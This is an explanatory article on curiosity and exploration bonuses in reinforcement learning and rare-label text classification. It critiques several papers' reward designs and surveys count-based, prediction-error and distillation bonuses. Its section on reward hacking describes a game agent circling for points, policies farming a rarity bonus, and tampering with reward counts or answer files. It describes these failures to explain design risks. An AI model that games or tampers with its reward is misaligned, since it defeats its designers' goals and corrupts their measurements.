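# Counterfactual curiosity rewards: using exploration bonuses to steer learning systems toward uncertain or rare cases

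## What a curiosity reward is, and what "counterfactual" means in it

A curiosity reward is extra reward that a machine-learning system receives during training for encountering new, uncertain or rare cases. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score for doing the job its designers care about is the task reward, or extrinsic reward. The extra score is the curiosity bonus, also called an exploration bonus or intrinsic reward. A counterfactual curiosity bonus depends on something that did not happen, such as an action the system did not choose or an altered version of the text it read.

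Designers use these bonuses when the task reward gives a system too little incentive to explore situations it rarely encounters. The bonus can fix that, but the system may also pursue the bonus instead of doing its task.

### A rare code in a pile of hospital notes

Suppose a hospital wants a program to read discharge notes and attach one diagnosis code to each. The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose a code for a note. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) defines a policy more generally, as a rule for choosing actions from past actions and observations. A rollout is one complete attempt, which here means reading and coding one note. After each rollout, a checker compares the program's code with the one a human coder chose and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the policy to make codes that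 earned points more likely on similar notes.

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 training notes and 20 of them concern a rare metabolic disease. A policy that never uses the code for that disease loses at most 20 of 10,000 possible points. A slight improvement on high blood pressure earns more, so training mostly adjusts the policy for that. The policy also learns by trial and error, so it can earn a point for the rare code only by trying it on one of those 20 notes. If it tries the code on each of them with probability one in a thousand, it will earn that point about once in fifty passes through the notes.

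The policy can also learn the wrong thing from its few successes. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Invariance and Counterfactual Learning Driven Cooperative Game for Multi-Label Classification* that models often rely on surface patterns that happen to accompany a rare label, and that these patterns stop holding when the data change. If all 20 notes came from the children's ward, the policy might learn to recognise the ward.

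A curiosity bonus changes the sum that training maximises:

total reward = task reward + weight × bonus

Suppose the bonus for a code is 1 divided by the square root of the number of times the policy has used that code, counting the present use. The first use earns a bonus of 1, the hundredth 0.1, and the ten-thousandth 0.01. Suppose also that, on a puzzling note, a common code already used 10,000 times has a 60% chance of being right, and a rare code never used before has a 20% chance. With a weight of 0.5 on the bonus, the common code is worth 0.6 + 0.005 on average and the rare code 0.2 + 0.5, so the policy tries the rare code and finds out what happens. By the hundredth use, the rare code is worth only 0.25 on such a note, and the policy has no reason to keep guessing it unless the earlier tries taught it which notes call for that code.

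The outcome depends heavily on the weight. With a weight of 0.1, the policy never tries the rare code on this note (0.3 against 0.601). With a weight of 5, it would still prefer the rare code on the hundredth use, at 0.7 against 0.65, even if it had learned nothing since the first.

In this field, "curiosity" mostly means an intrinsic reward added to the task reward, though some designs use the intrinsic reward alone. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) distinguishes these two approaches and argues that they match biological curiosity poorly.

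### Uncertain, noisy and rare cases

Uncertainty is an obvious basis for the bonus, but more data reduces only some of it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the usual technical names for the two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty, or reducible uncertainty, comes from lack of knowledge about the model or its parameters, and more data or better theory can in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, is randomness in the process that produces the data, and more data does not reduce it.

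In the hospital, the policy is uncertain about the metabolic disease because it has been trained on only 20 notes, and 200 more would help. The uncertainty is noise when a note is written so vaguely that competent human coders split evenly between two codes, because thousands more notes like it will not reveal which code the next coder will pick.

The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the system can observe. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, observes that more samples reduce the epistemic part, while measuring more features per sample reduces the aleatoric part and can increase the epistemic part. If the hospital attached blood results to its vague notes, the coders' choices might become predictable, but the policy would have to learn to read the results.

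*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises a stronger objection to the word "reducible". It constructs a case in which no amount of ordinary training data reveals a hidden fact, but a single observation from elsewhere settles it exactly. The uncertainty is still ignorance, since anyone who knew the fact would have none. For example, a policy would learn nothing about the metabolic disease from another million notes from a hospital that never treats it, but might learn something from one note from a specialist clinic. This limits curiosity bonuses, which can only steer a policy toward places its actions can reach. A policy that codes a fixed set of notes cannot request notes from elsewhere.

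Noise causes the best-known failure of curiosity bonuses, the "noisy TV" problem. If the bonus is the system's error in predicting what it will see next, a screen full of static produces a large bonus indefinitely. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) explains that this happens because the system cannot predict the screen's next state. Viteri and colleagues build a cleaner version, a machine whose display responds to button presses with random digits and colours according to a rule the system already knows. The system has nothing left to learn from the display, but some standard intrinsic rewards still favour keeping it on.

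Rarity is yet another property. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) lists novelty and uncertainty as separate quantities that a designer might measure. Novelty is lower when the system has met similar things more often or more recently. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when probability spreads evenly over several answers. A rare disease whose notes always contain its unmistakable name is hardly uncertain after a handful of examples, so a bonus for rarity can reward cases the policy has already mastered. The vague notes may arrive every day and stay uncertain permanently, so a bonus for uncertainty can reward cases nobody could master.

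Rarity and reducible uncertainty often overlap in practice. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) identifies a lack of adequate data, including data on rare events, as the main source of uncertainty in AI, and treats this uncertainty as reducible. The overlap is presumably why designers use rarity as a proxy for what is worth learning about, and it will often be a decent one.

### Earning the reward without doing the job

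Reward hacking means earning high reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to measure. It can happen without a curiosity bonus. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, and the program learned to circle through three scoring targets instead of finishing the race. But each term added to the reward can also be hacked, and a bonus for rare events is especially open to two forms of hacking.

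Farming is repeating an event that earns a bonus each time. Suppose the hospital's designers compute the bonus from how often each code occurs in the training notes, rather than from a running count of the policy's own choices. The bonus then never shrinks, however often the policy chooses a code. With a weight of 10, the metabolic code earns 10/√20, about 2.2 points, on every note, even when it is wrong. A correct code that occurs in 3,000 notes earns 1 point plus a bonus of about 0.2. The policy that maximises total points therefore diagnoses nearly everyone with a rare metabolic disease.

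Tampering means changing the quantities used to compute the reward. If the bonus uses a running count and the program can write to the file that stores it, erasing the file makes every code new again. Overwriting the human coder's answers would likewise tamper with the task reward. A program that only outputs codes lacks the access needed to tamper, but it can still farm rewards through the ordinary actions of its job.

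### Four uses of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. *Valerant* (2026), a paper on software that maps game worlds by simulating moves before making them, gives the version most common in this field, which is how the future would change if the action were different but everything up to the present stayed the same. In the physical world, we can observe only the outcome of the action taken. The outcomes of other actions have to come from a model, or from someone who knows them and is willing to reveal them. Curiosity researchers use the word in at least four ways, which lead to quite different rewards.

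Psychologists use "counterfactual" to describe the outcome of an option that a person did not choose. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) defines counterfactual information this way. For example, a shopper who buys one lottery ticket and then checks the numbers on the one she left behind is seeking counterfactual information.

Viteri and colleagues treat the alternative as a whole policy. They ask how well the record one policy collects can substitute for the record a different policy would have collected.

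In classification, a counterfactual is usually a training input that someone has altered in chosen respects to see whether the prediction changes. Fan and colleagues use the word in this sense in the exact phrase "counterfactual curiosity reward", which names one component of their 2025 system for labeling text and is not a standard method. The name is slightly misleading because the reward's counterfactual term rewards predictions that stay the same on the altered text, which most people would not call curiosity.

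The remaining use concerns teams. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, want each agent in a group to earn credit for its own contribution to the group's exploration, so that five robots don't all search the same crater. The natural question is what the team would have observed without that agent. What they compute is a little different. They keep the other agents' current observations, replace this agent's observation with the one it had a step earlier, and compare how probable the two observations are given its teammates':

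log p(actual observation | teammates) − log p(previous observation | teammates)

So in the comparison, the agent remains present but stands still for one step. The printed formula favours observations that fit the team's past behaviour, and the text describes the reward that way. However, the algorithm negates the difference before using it as the reward, which favours unusual observations. Anyone reusing the reward will need to choose which version they want.

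Two related methods are easily confused with counterfactual curiosity rewards. "Causal curiosity" rewards a system for actions that reveal one causal factor at a time. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the lack of counterfactuals as this method's main drawback. *ReLAX* (2021) uses an ordinary novelty bonus as its curiosity reward to help a system search for counterfactual examples.

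### What people give up to learn what might have been

The psychological sense has the most direct experimental evidence, though that evidence is about people. In *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama, 2021), 150 adults (30 in each of five experiments) played 60 rounds apiece of a balloon game. A player chose how many times to pump a balloon, from 1 to 12, and earned points for each pump unless the balloon burst. The bursting point was random in every round, and players were told this. After each round, the player could ask to see how far the balloon could have been pumped before bursting. Players who asked after a win would almost always learn that they could have won more.

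Players asked to look after 46% of their winning rounds on average. They asked after 67% when looking was free, 44% when it required a five-second wait, 46% and 56% in the two experiments that required physical effort (rapid key presses), and 18% when they lost 5 points by looking. So people were willing to wait or make an effort to look, but much less willing to give up points.

Looking at the limit made players feel worse. Feeling worse went with more pumping in the next round, and more pumping lowered the chance of winning it. This indirect effect of looking on losing was statistically detectable but tiny, and the indirect effect on points was indistinguishable from zero. Players were already too cautious (they pumped about 5 times, when 6 or 7 would have been best), so pumping a little more helped slightly, but pumping a lot more hurt considerably. In simulations, players who adjusted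 to the revealed limit scored between 0.014 points more and 0.086 points less per round than players who adjusted only to the win or loss. Each simulated round was worth up to 12 points.

FitzGibbon and colleagues tested whether players looked only because they believed the information would help them later. In a preregistered experiment, 361 people played ten practice rounds, then a single round for money with nothing afterwards. Of the 216 who won, 153 (71%) accepted a 30-second wait to see what they had missed. Their mood fell far more than that of the winners who declined. Because people chose whether to look, the two groups may have differed anyway. But the size of the missed winnings, which depended partly on a random limit, predicted the drop in mood only among those who looked. This makes it hard to attribute the drop to the sort of person who looks.

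Lau and colleagues repeated the game in a brain scanner and analysed 38 people, who asked to see the limit after 52% of winning rounds. Deciding to look, compared with deciding not to, was associated with more activity in the caudate and in the midbrain's substantia nigra and ventral tegmental area, which earlier work links to motivation for food and money. The nucleus accumbens, another part of the reward system, showed no difference. The effects were modest and correlational. It may matter more here that winners who had pumped only a little, and so should have been less sure of the limit, were no more likely to ask to see it.

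The lesson for reward design is only that a learner can want information without benefiting from it. The balloon game can't show how often this happens, because the researchers designed it to make the information nearly useless. In *Counterfactual curiosity*, Fitzgibbon and Murayama (2022) review similar behaviour in young children and in macaques, which gave up water to see the result of a gamble they had not chosen. They argue that the habit is a mistake only inside the experiment and is probably beneficial over a lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which information will be useful.

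## Rare labels in a fixed dataset, by reweighting or by a curiosity reward

In the hospital example, the program doesn't need to explore, because a human coder has already chosen a code for each of the 10,000 training notes and the hospital can show the program the correct code. This is supervised learning. The program gives every code a probability, and training minimises a loss, usually −log(p), where p is the probability of the correct code. The program learns from all 20 metabolic notes on every pass, even if it would never have guessed their code. If it learned by earning points instead, it could earn one for the rare code only by trying that code on the right note.

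There are still only 20 such notes, though, and a bonus cannot add more, because the program's choices do not affect which notes it sees. In a fixed dataset, a bonus can only change how much each note or each kind of mistake counts in training. Designers have simpler ways to do that, so a curiosity reward is worth using only if it works better than they do.

### Making rare examples count for more

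Inverse-frequency weighting divides the loss on each example by the number of examples with the same label. If high blood pressure has 3,000 notes and the metabolic disease has 20, each metabolic note counts 150 times as much as a blood pressure note.

Weights this large cause false alarms. If a note has a 2% chance of being metabolic and a 98% chance of being high blood pressure, a program that minimised the weighted loss exactly would give the metabolic code a probability of 75%. Fan and colleagues use milder weights, dividing by the fourth root of the frequency. A metabolic note then counts 3.5 times as much as a high blood pressure note, and the note in the example gets a metabolic probability of about 7%.

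Resampling shows the program rare examples more often, or drops some of the common ones. Showing a note ten times has about the same average effect as multiplying its loss by ten. This causes problems in multi-label classification, where one text can have several labels. If most metabolic notes also carry the label for high blood pressure, repeating them repeats that common label too. *Curiosity Meets Cooperation* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) warns that simple resampling distorts how often labels occur together.

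Focal loss weights examples by difficulty rather than by label frequency. It multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p) raised to a power, often 2, where p is the probability the program gives the correct label. With a power of 2, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, while one at p = 0.1 keeps 81%. Rare labels benefit because the program usually predicts them poorly. But the vague notes on which human coders split evenly also keep more of their loss, and they stay hard to predict however long training lasts.

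None of these methods adds information. If all 20 metabolic notes came from the children's ward, weighting them more heavily makes the program rely more on signs of the ward. Altered examples are an attempt to fix this by checking whether a prediction stays the same after changes to words that shouldn't matter.

### How the Causal Cooperative Game works

Fan and colleagues' counterfactual curiosity reward is part of a system called the Causal Cooperative Game, which also uses the mild weights described above and several other components.

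The system uses RoBERTa, an existing language model, to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers. It then learns the strength of the link between each pair of labels. Training pulls each strength toward a target that gives equal weight to how often the two labels occur together and how similar their meanings are. Errors on links that involve a rare label count 1.5 times as much as other errors.

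These links divide the labels into non-overlapping groups. Each group has its own small predictor, called a player, which uses only the links inside that group. There are five players by default. The name comes from game theory, since each player has its own reward but they label the text together.

Fan and colleagues call the links causal, and some look sensible. On a collection of medical texts, the system linked atherosclerosis to coronary artery disease with a strength of 0.85. But it also linked "Humans" to "Risk Factors" with a strength of 0.80, which is hard to read as cause and effect. The training target gives little help in telling cause from effect, because co-occurrence and similarity of meaning, as usually measured, are the same in both directions.

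For each training text, the system also makes an altered copy. It changes roughly 10–15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), hiding some and replacing others with random words. Where feasible, it concentrates on tokens that seem to matter little to the prediction. Each player labels both copies, and its reward is

rare-label accuracy + β × disagreement with the other players − γ × change in prediction on the altered text

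where β and γ are weights that vary during training.

A separate component, the causal invariance loss, is similar to the last term. It trains the system to represent three rewordings of each text alike. The rewordings are made by swapping synonyms and by translating the text into another language and back.

### The rare-label term

For each label in its group, a player earns 1/(1 + freq) if its answer is correct, and the system averages these amounts over the group. Fan and colleagues don't specify whether "freq" is the number of training examples with the label or their share of the dataset, and the two give very different rewards.

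If freq is a count, a label seen 10 times gets a reward of 1/11, or 0.091, and a label seen 1,000 times gets about 0.001, so the rarer label's reward is 91 times as large. If freq is a share, a label on 1% of examples gets 1/1.01, or 0.99, and a label on 50% gets 1/1.5, or 0.67, so the rarer label's reward is only about 1.5 times as large. With shares, no label's reward can be more than twice another's, and labels on 1% and 0.1% of examples get almost the same reward.

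Freq is more likely to mean a share. Yang and Wang (2026) define it that way in a nearly identical term in *A Scalable Curiosity-Driven Game-Theoretic Framework*, and both also worked on the Causal Cooperative Game. If freq is a share, the term hardly favours rare labels.

The term also rewards the player for correctly leaving a label off. A player that never uses the metabolic label is right on 9,980 of the 10,000 notes, so it earns 99.8% of the reward available for that label. Raising the label's weight doesn't help, because it applies equally to missed cases and false alarms. The player still does best to answer "yes" only when the disease is more likely than not. The weight matters only when improving on one label means getting worse at another.

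The direct reweighting in the same system, by contrast, pushes it to use rare labels more readily, because the fourth-root weight in Fan and colleagues' printed loss multiplies only the term for labels that are present.

This reward is safer in one respect than the hospital bonus that led to farming, because a player earns the rare-label term only by answering correctly.

### Disagreement and stability

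The second term measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions match and has no upper limit. It is the only term that resembles exploration, because it encourages players to try answers that the others don't give. Exploration normally helps by bringing in data that can settle the disagreement, but these players see the same texts whatever they predict.

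A player can also earn this term by making its prediction less accurate. Suppose a label is absent and the other players give it a probability of 1%. A player that raises its own probability from 1% to 30% increases its divergence from 0 to 0.78. If "yes" requires a probability above 50%, its answer is still a correct "no", so it keeps its rare-label reward. Its ordinary loss increases too, because −log(p) for the correct answer rises by about 0.35. Whether the player benefits overall depends on the weight of the reward relative to the loss, which Fan and colleagues don't give.

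It isn't clear how their system computes the term, because the players' groups have no labels in common and so no other player is responsible for the same label. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem in a related system by letting groups overlap and measuring disagreement only on shared labels. They also use a bounded measure of disagreement and multiply it by at most 0.12 by default, which leaves much less to gain from disagreeing for its own sake.

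The third term uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. If a label's probability falls from 80% on the original text to 75% on the altered one, the divergence is about 0.002; if it falls to 40%, the divergence is about 0.086. The system subtracts the divergence, so a new or surprising text gets no extra reward.

Whether stability is good depends on which words change. If the system replaces "children's ward" in a note about a metabolic disease, a player that relied on that phrase will change its prediction and lose reward, as the designer intends. If the system replaces the name of the disease, the prediction perhaps ought to change, but the stability term still penalises the player for changing it.

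Choosing unimportant tokens is supposed to prevent this second case, but it may also prevent the first. Fan and colleagues identify such tokens partly from gradients, which measure how strongly the model's prediction responds to each token. If the model already relies on the ward, "ward" will look important, so the system will tend to leave it unchanged and the shortcut would survive. To test for reliance on the ward, someone would have to write versions of the notes that change the ward but keep the disease.

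A player can also satisfy the stability term perfectly by giving the same answer to every text. When a label is very rare, always answering "no" is nearly optimal for the accuracy term too.

### What the experiments found

Fan and colleagues mainly report F1 and mean average precision (mAP). F1 combines precision (the share of a system's "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). A system that finds 10 of the 20 metabolic notes and wrongly flags 10 others has an F1 of 50%. A system that finds none has an F1 of 0, however many correct absences it records, so F1 penalizes a failure that the curiosity reward does not. mAP measures how well the system ranks true cases above false ones, averaged over labels.

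On four text datasets, the Causal Cooperative Game beat the best competing system by 0.5 to 1.6 points in rare-label F1. The gain was 0.5 points on DBpedia (derived from Wikipedia), 0.8 on 20 Newsgroups (forum posts), 0.9 to 1.1 on Ohsumed (medical texts), and 0.9 to 1.6 on Reuters (news).

The system was compared with RoBERTa by itself and five other text classifiers, none of them designed for rare labels. So the comparison doesn't show that the system beats RoBERTa with focal loss or inverse-frequency weights, which a designer would try first. The 20 Newsgroups dataset also doesn't test rare labels well, because in its usual form the posts are spread almost evenly over 20 groups.

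An ablation, which removes one component at a time, is more informative. These are the results on DBpedia, in percent:

| Component removed | mAP | Rare-label F1 | Drop in rare-label F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.15 | 78.23 | |
| Links between labels | 87.58 | 76.17 | 2.06 |
| Causal invariance loss | 87.31 | 75.84 | 2.39 |
| Curiosity reward | 86.72 | 75.06 | 3.17 |
| Division into players | 86.05 | 74.22 | 4.01 |
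| Direct rare-label enhancement | 88.03 | 72.95 | 5.28 |

If the results are taken at face value, the curiosity reward adds 3.17 points on top of direct reweighting, which was used both with and without the reward. Direct reweighting adds more, 5.28 points. In a separate test, even the factor of 1.5 on links involving rare labels added 2.62 points.

The curiosity reward also seems less specific to rare labels. Removing it lowered mAP by 2.43 points, about twice the 1.12 points lost by removing direct enhancement. This would fit the arithmetic above, in which the rare-label term differs little between rare and common labels. The reward might help by making predictions steadier in general.

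The ablation removed all three terms of the reward together, so it can't show which of them helped. Fan and colleagues also varied γ, the weight of the stability term. Halving its peak value from 1 to 0.5 reduced rare-label F1 by 1.65 points, and raising the peak to 1.5 reduced F1 by 0.35. This suggests that some stability helps, but they don't report a run with γ at zero and the other terms intact.

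They did run a test where stability should matter most, training on the earlier 75% of articles in a Reuters news archive and testing on later ones, whose topics and language had shifted. Rare-label F1 fell by 7.44 points for the full system and 16.43 for RoBERTa. But the only component they removed in this experiment was the causal invariance loss, so the result doesn't show whether the curiosity reward helped.

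### Reasons to distrust the numbers

Fan and colleagues' tables give one number per system, with no repeated runs or error ranges. Yang and Wang report standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points in rare-label F1 over three runs, although mostly on images. With that much variation, chance could easily explain a gain of 0.5 points but would be less likely to explain a drop of 3.17 points.

Errors in the description of the reward make it impossible to reproduce exactly. The printed accuracy test compares the true label with itself, so it always succeeds, and every player receives the full rare-label term whatever it predicts. This is almost certainly a slip, since Yang and Wang's version compares the predicted label with the true one.

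A bigger gap is that the published algorithm doesn't show where the curiosity reward enters the update. It computes the reward, then updates the model with the invariance loss and the weighted cross-entropy loss. The reward could be an extra term in the loss or a reward for reinforcement learning, and these would behave differently.

The main text and the appendix also give conflicting schedules for β and γ. In the main text, both weights start at 1, with β increasing early in training and γ later. In the appendix, β falls steadily from 1 to 0.2 while γ rises from 0.2 to 1, which puts much less weight on stability at the start.

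The rare-label scores are also hard to interpret. The full system scores 78.23% on DBpedia in the ablation but 62.9% and 52.9% in the main comparison, where the scores supposedly cover the rarest 30% and 40% of labels. Fan and colleagues don't give the threshold for the ablation. It may be 20%, a threshold they mention but don't report results for in the main comparison.

In the main comparison, every system on every dataset scores lower when the threshold rises to include more common labels. If the score is a plain average over labels, the DBpedia figures imply that the rarest 30% of labels average 62.9% and the next 10% average only 22.9%, which would be strange because those labels are more common. The pattern would make more sense if the threshold percentages meant something else, such as the share of rare examples deleted before training, which is how Xiao and colleagues use similar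 percentages.

In *CCG*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present the conference version of the work, with a different title and the same abstract, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

### Similar systems without altered texts

Xiao and colleagues describe a system called Curiosity-Driven Game-Theoretic Multi-Label Learning, as do Yang and Wang. The system keeps the players, the rare-label term and the disagreement term, but does not use altered examples. Its results therefore help to show how well the rest of the reward works without them.

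On Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labels, Yang and Wang found that removing the curiosity reward reduced rare-label F1 from 79.2% to 75.2%. On the larger COCO collection, rare-label F1 fell from 49.3% to 46.1%. These are averages over three runs with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. A curiosity reward can apparently produce gains of this size without counterfactuals.

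It is less clear that rarity is responsible. Both papers define freq as a share, so the rarest label has at most twice the weight of the most common one. Yang and Wang's rare-label term, as printed, also does not help train the players. They train by following the gradient of the reward, but this term depends on yes-or-no answers, which stay the same under almost any tiny change to the model, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

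Xiao and colleagues fix this by replacing the yes-or-no test with the log of the probability that the player assigned to the correct answer. The rare-label part of the curiosity reward is then a reweighted version of the ordinary loss. They conclude that this part is the main source of the gain on rare labels, but they never test the disagreement term without it.

Neither paper tests the same set of players with ordinary class weights in place of the curiosity reward. Yang and Wang do test a single predictor with rarity weights, which scored 74.8% on Pascal VOC and 45.9% on COCO. Those scores are well below the full system's and slightly below those of several players with no curiosity reward. Because the single predictor and the full system differ in both the number of players and the reward, comparing them can't separate the two effects.

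The two papers don't amount to two replications either, since most scores in their main tables differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Where they differ by more, the difference affects the conclusion. With half of the rare examples deleted from Mediamill, a video dataset, Yang and Wang report 38.5% against 32.6% for the next best system, while Xiao and colleagues report 33.9% against 32.5%. Xiao and colleagues' system scored 38.4% with 40% of the rare examples deleted, so Yang and Wang may have copied a figure from that easier condition.

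Xiao and colleagues also offer a proof that the reward keeps players from neglecting rare labels. They claim that training raises a player's score for a rare label as long as the player misses some cases of it. The proof includes the upward push from missed cases but omits the downward push from texts without the label.

As a counterexample, suppose one player assigns the metabolic label a probability of 0.2% on every hospital note, so it misses all 20 metabolic notes. Each note pushes the score by the true answer (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. The metabolic notes push it up by 20 × 0.998 = 19.96, and the other 9,980 notes push it down by 9,980 × 0.002, which is also 19.96. These totals cancel, and a rarity weight doesn't change that because it multiplies both equally. The player can still improve by learning to tell metabolic notes from the others, but the ordinary loss already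 rewards that.

The weight on the curiosity reward affects the results, although both papers claim gains without manual tuning. In Yang and Wang's tests on Pascal VOC, rare-label F1 was highest with a weight between 0.3 and 0.6 and declined above 0.7. Extra players also lengthen training, while class weights add almost no time. Each training pass through COCO took 5,920 seconds with three players and 2,150 with one.

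*NBCG* (2026) also uses label groups but divides influence between them by Nash bargaining, which seeks the outcome with the largest product of each group's gain over a fallback level. If a common group has gained 0.4 and a rare group 0.1, another 0.01 for the common group raises the product by 2.5%, while the same amount for the rare group raises it by 10%. Training therefore favours whichever group has gained least so far. This is a form of reweighting in which the weights depend on each group's performance rather than its number of examples. According to the plain-language summary published with the abstract, the method performs better on rare labels. Neither the summary nor the abstract mentions a curiosity reward.

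## Scoring how new or uncertain a case is

A curiosity bonus can do more when a system's choices determine what data it receives. Suppose the hospital also has 100,000 uncoded notes, and the program can choose which ones to send to a human coder. It can collect more examples of the metabolic disease by sending notes that might describe it. A system that acts in a game or a building, usually called an agent, has similar control when it chooses which door to open.

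The designer has to decide how to score these choices. Researchers have mostly compared scoring methods in video games and mazes, where exploring takes few resources and they can add noise on purpose.

### Counting visits

The simplest score is a count, like the earlier bonus for codes the program had seldom used:

bonus = 1/√N

where N is the number of times the agent has met a state or tried an action in it. At N = 4 the bonus is 0.5, and at N = 100 it is 0.1. A hundred visits to one place earn about 18.6 in total, while one visit to each of a hundred new places earns 100.

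The bonus uses a square root because the likely error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The bonus therefore tracks how wrong the agent's estimate of an action's value might still be. It takes very little computation, because the system only has to look up one number and add 1 to it.

Counting breaks down when the state is a picture. Two screens in a video game rarely match exactly, so N is nearly always 0. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replace it with a pseudo-count, an estimate of N that they read off a density model (a program that gives each image a probability). Call that probability ρ. After the agent sees the image, the model updates and gives the same image a higher probability, ρ′. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1),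 where n is the total number of images so far. Solving for N gives

pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A big jump from ρ to ρ′ means the image is unfamiliar. If ρ is 0.04 and ρ′ is 0.05, the pseudo-count is 3.8. If ρ′ is only 0.0404, the pseudo-count is about 96.

Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. By the end of the trial, the chicken had stood at the start about 140,000 times and reached the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers and had a different ratio, but the start still had the higher pseudo-count, and the pseudo-count for a crossing was almost zero the first time it happened. So a pseudo-count can rank cases by familiarity, though a bonus based on it may fade more slowly than one based on true counts.

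Bellemare and colleagues then added a bonus of 0.05/√(pseudo-count + 0.01) to the task reward in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very few points. The agent earns a bonus of 0.5 for a new image and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. Within 50 million frames, it learned to travel through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, at a time when most published agents scored close to zero. The method also had to update a density model on every frame, so they chose a crude model that learns quickly.

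Noise that never repeats can make either kind of count misleading. A television with ten channels soon becomes familiar, but static shows a new pattern every time, so N never grows unless the density model treats all static patterns as alike.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

Another approach trains a second network to predict what the agent will see after each action, and pays the agent when the prediction is poor:

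bonus = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

Researchers call this quantity surprise. Many systems instead use the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations. Either bonus leads an agent to events whose consequences it hasn't learned to predict, but requires training another network.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with squared prediction error as the only reward. Predicting raw pixels worked badly, so their networks predicted a compressed summary of each image. When the summary kept whatever helps identify the agent's last action, the curious agents outscored randomly acting ones in 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to put points where new things happen. If so, the result is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody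 designed to be interesting.

Burda and colleagues also built a nine-room maze with a single reward at the far end. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found it, but agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

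This is the noisy-television problem, and a short formula explains it. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that, for an ideal predictor,

average surprise = information gain + noise

Information gain is what the agent learns from the observation about how its environment works, and noise is the surprise that remains however much it learns. Suppose the television has eight equally likely channels. The agent learns what the remote control does in the first few presses. After that it has nothing left to learn, but it still gets log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise from each press and none from a corridor it knows well.

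This can happen even when the environment isn't random. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes an agent that was supposed to search a maze but spent its time marking the walls with a laser-like gadget. The marks followed fixed rules, but these were too hard for the agent's predictor to learn, so it mispredicted the result of every shot.

### Scoring familiarity without predicting the future

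Random network distillation avoids predicting what comes next. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), two networks receive the same image. The target network has random weights that never change, and the predictor network learns to copy the target's output on images the agent has seen:

bonus = (predictor's output − target's output)², summed over the outputs

The predictor copies well on familiar kinds of image, so its error roughly indicates how often it has been trained on similar ones. A television with eight channels eventually stops producing a bonus, because the predictor only has to learn the channels, not the order in which they appear. Static that keeps showing unfamiliar images can go on producing a bonus for much longer.

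The method needs only one trained network besides the policy, but the bonus can be unreliable. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the bonus depends on initializing the random target network properly, and that it fades as the predictor learns to copy the target even on images the agent has rarely seen. A rare case could then look familiar before the agent has learned anything about it. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistent bonuses by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it.

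In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), Savinov, Lillicrap and their colleagues introduced a bonus for places that take effort to reach. The agent stores past observations in a memory, and a network estimates how many steps separate them from the current one. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the agent earns a bonus and adds the new observation to the memory (*A Short Survey On Memory Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The researchers train the network to guess whether two observations came close together in time or far apart.

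After enough channel changes, every show is in memory and the television becomes less attractive to the agent. Savinov and Lillicrap claim only that their agent is less prone to the problem. That modest claim seems right, because the argument only works if the number of shows is limited.

### Disagreement, information gain and learning progress

The remaining signals try to separate what an agent can learn from what it can't.

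Disagreement uses several predictors that start from different random weights:

bonus = variance of their predictions

If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the same event, the variance of their predictions is 0.06. If the event is a fair coin flip that gives 0 or 1, all three predictions will drift toward 0.5 as the models see more flips, and the variance will approach zero even though every prediction is still wrong by 0.5. Noise can still attract the agent early on, before the predictions converge. A rare case that all the models misjudge in the same way gets no bonus. Prediction also takes more computation as the number of models grows.

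Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its environment works:

bonus = KL(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

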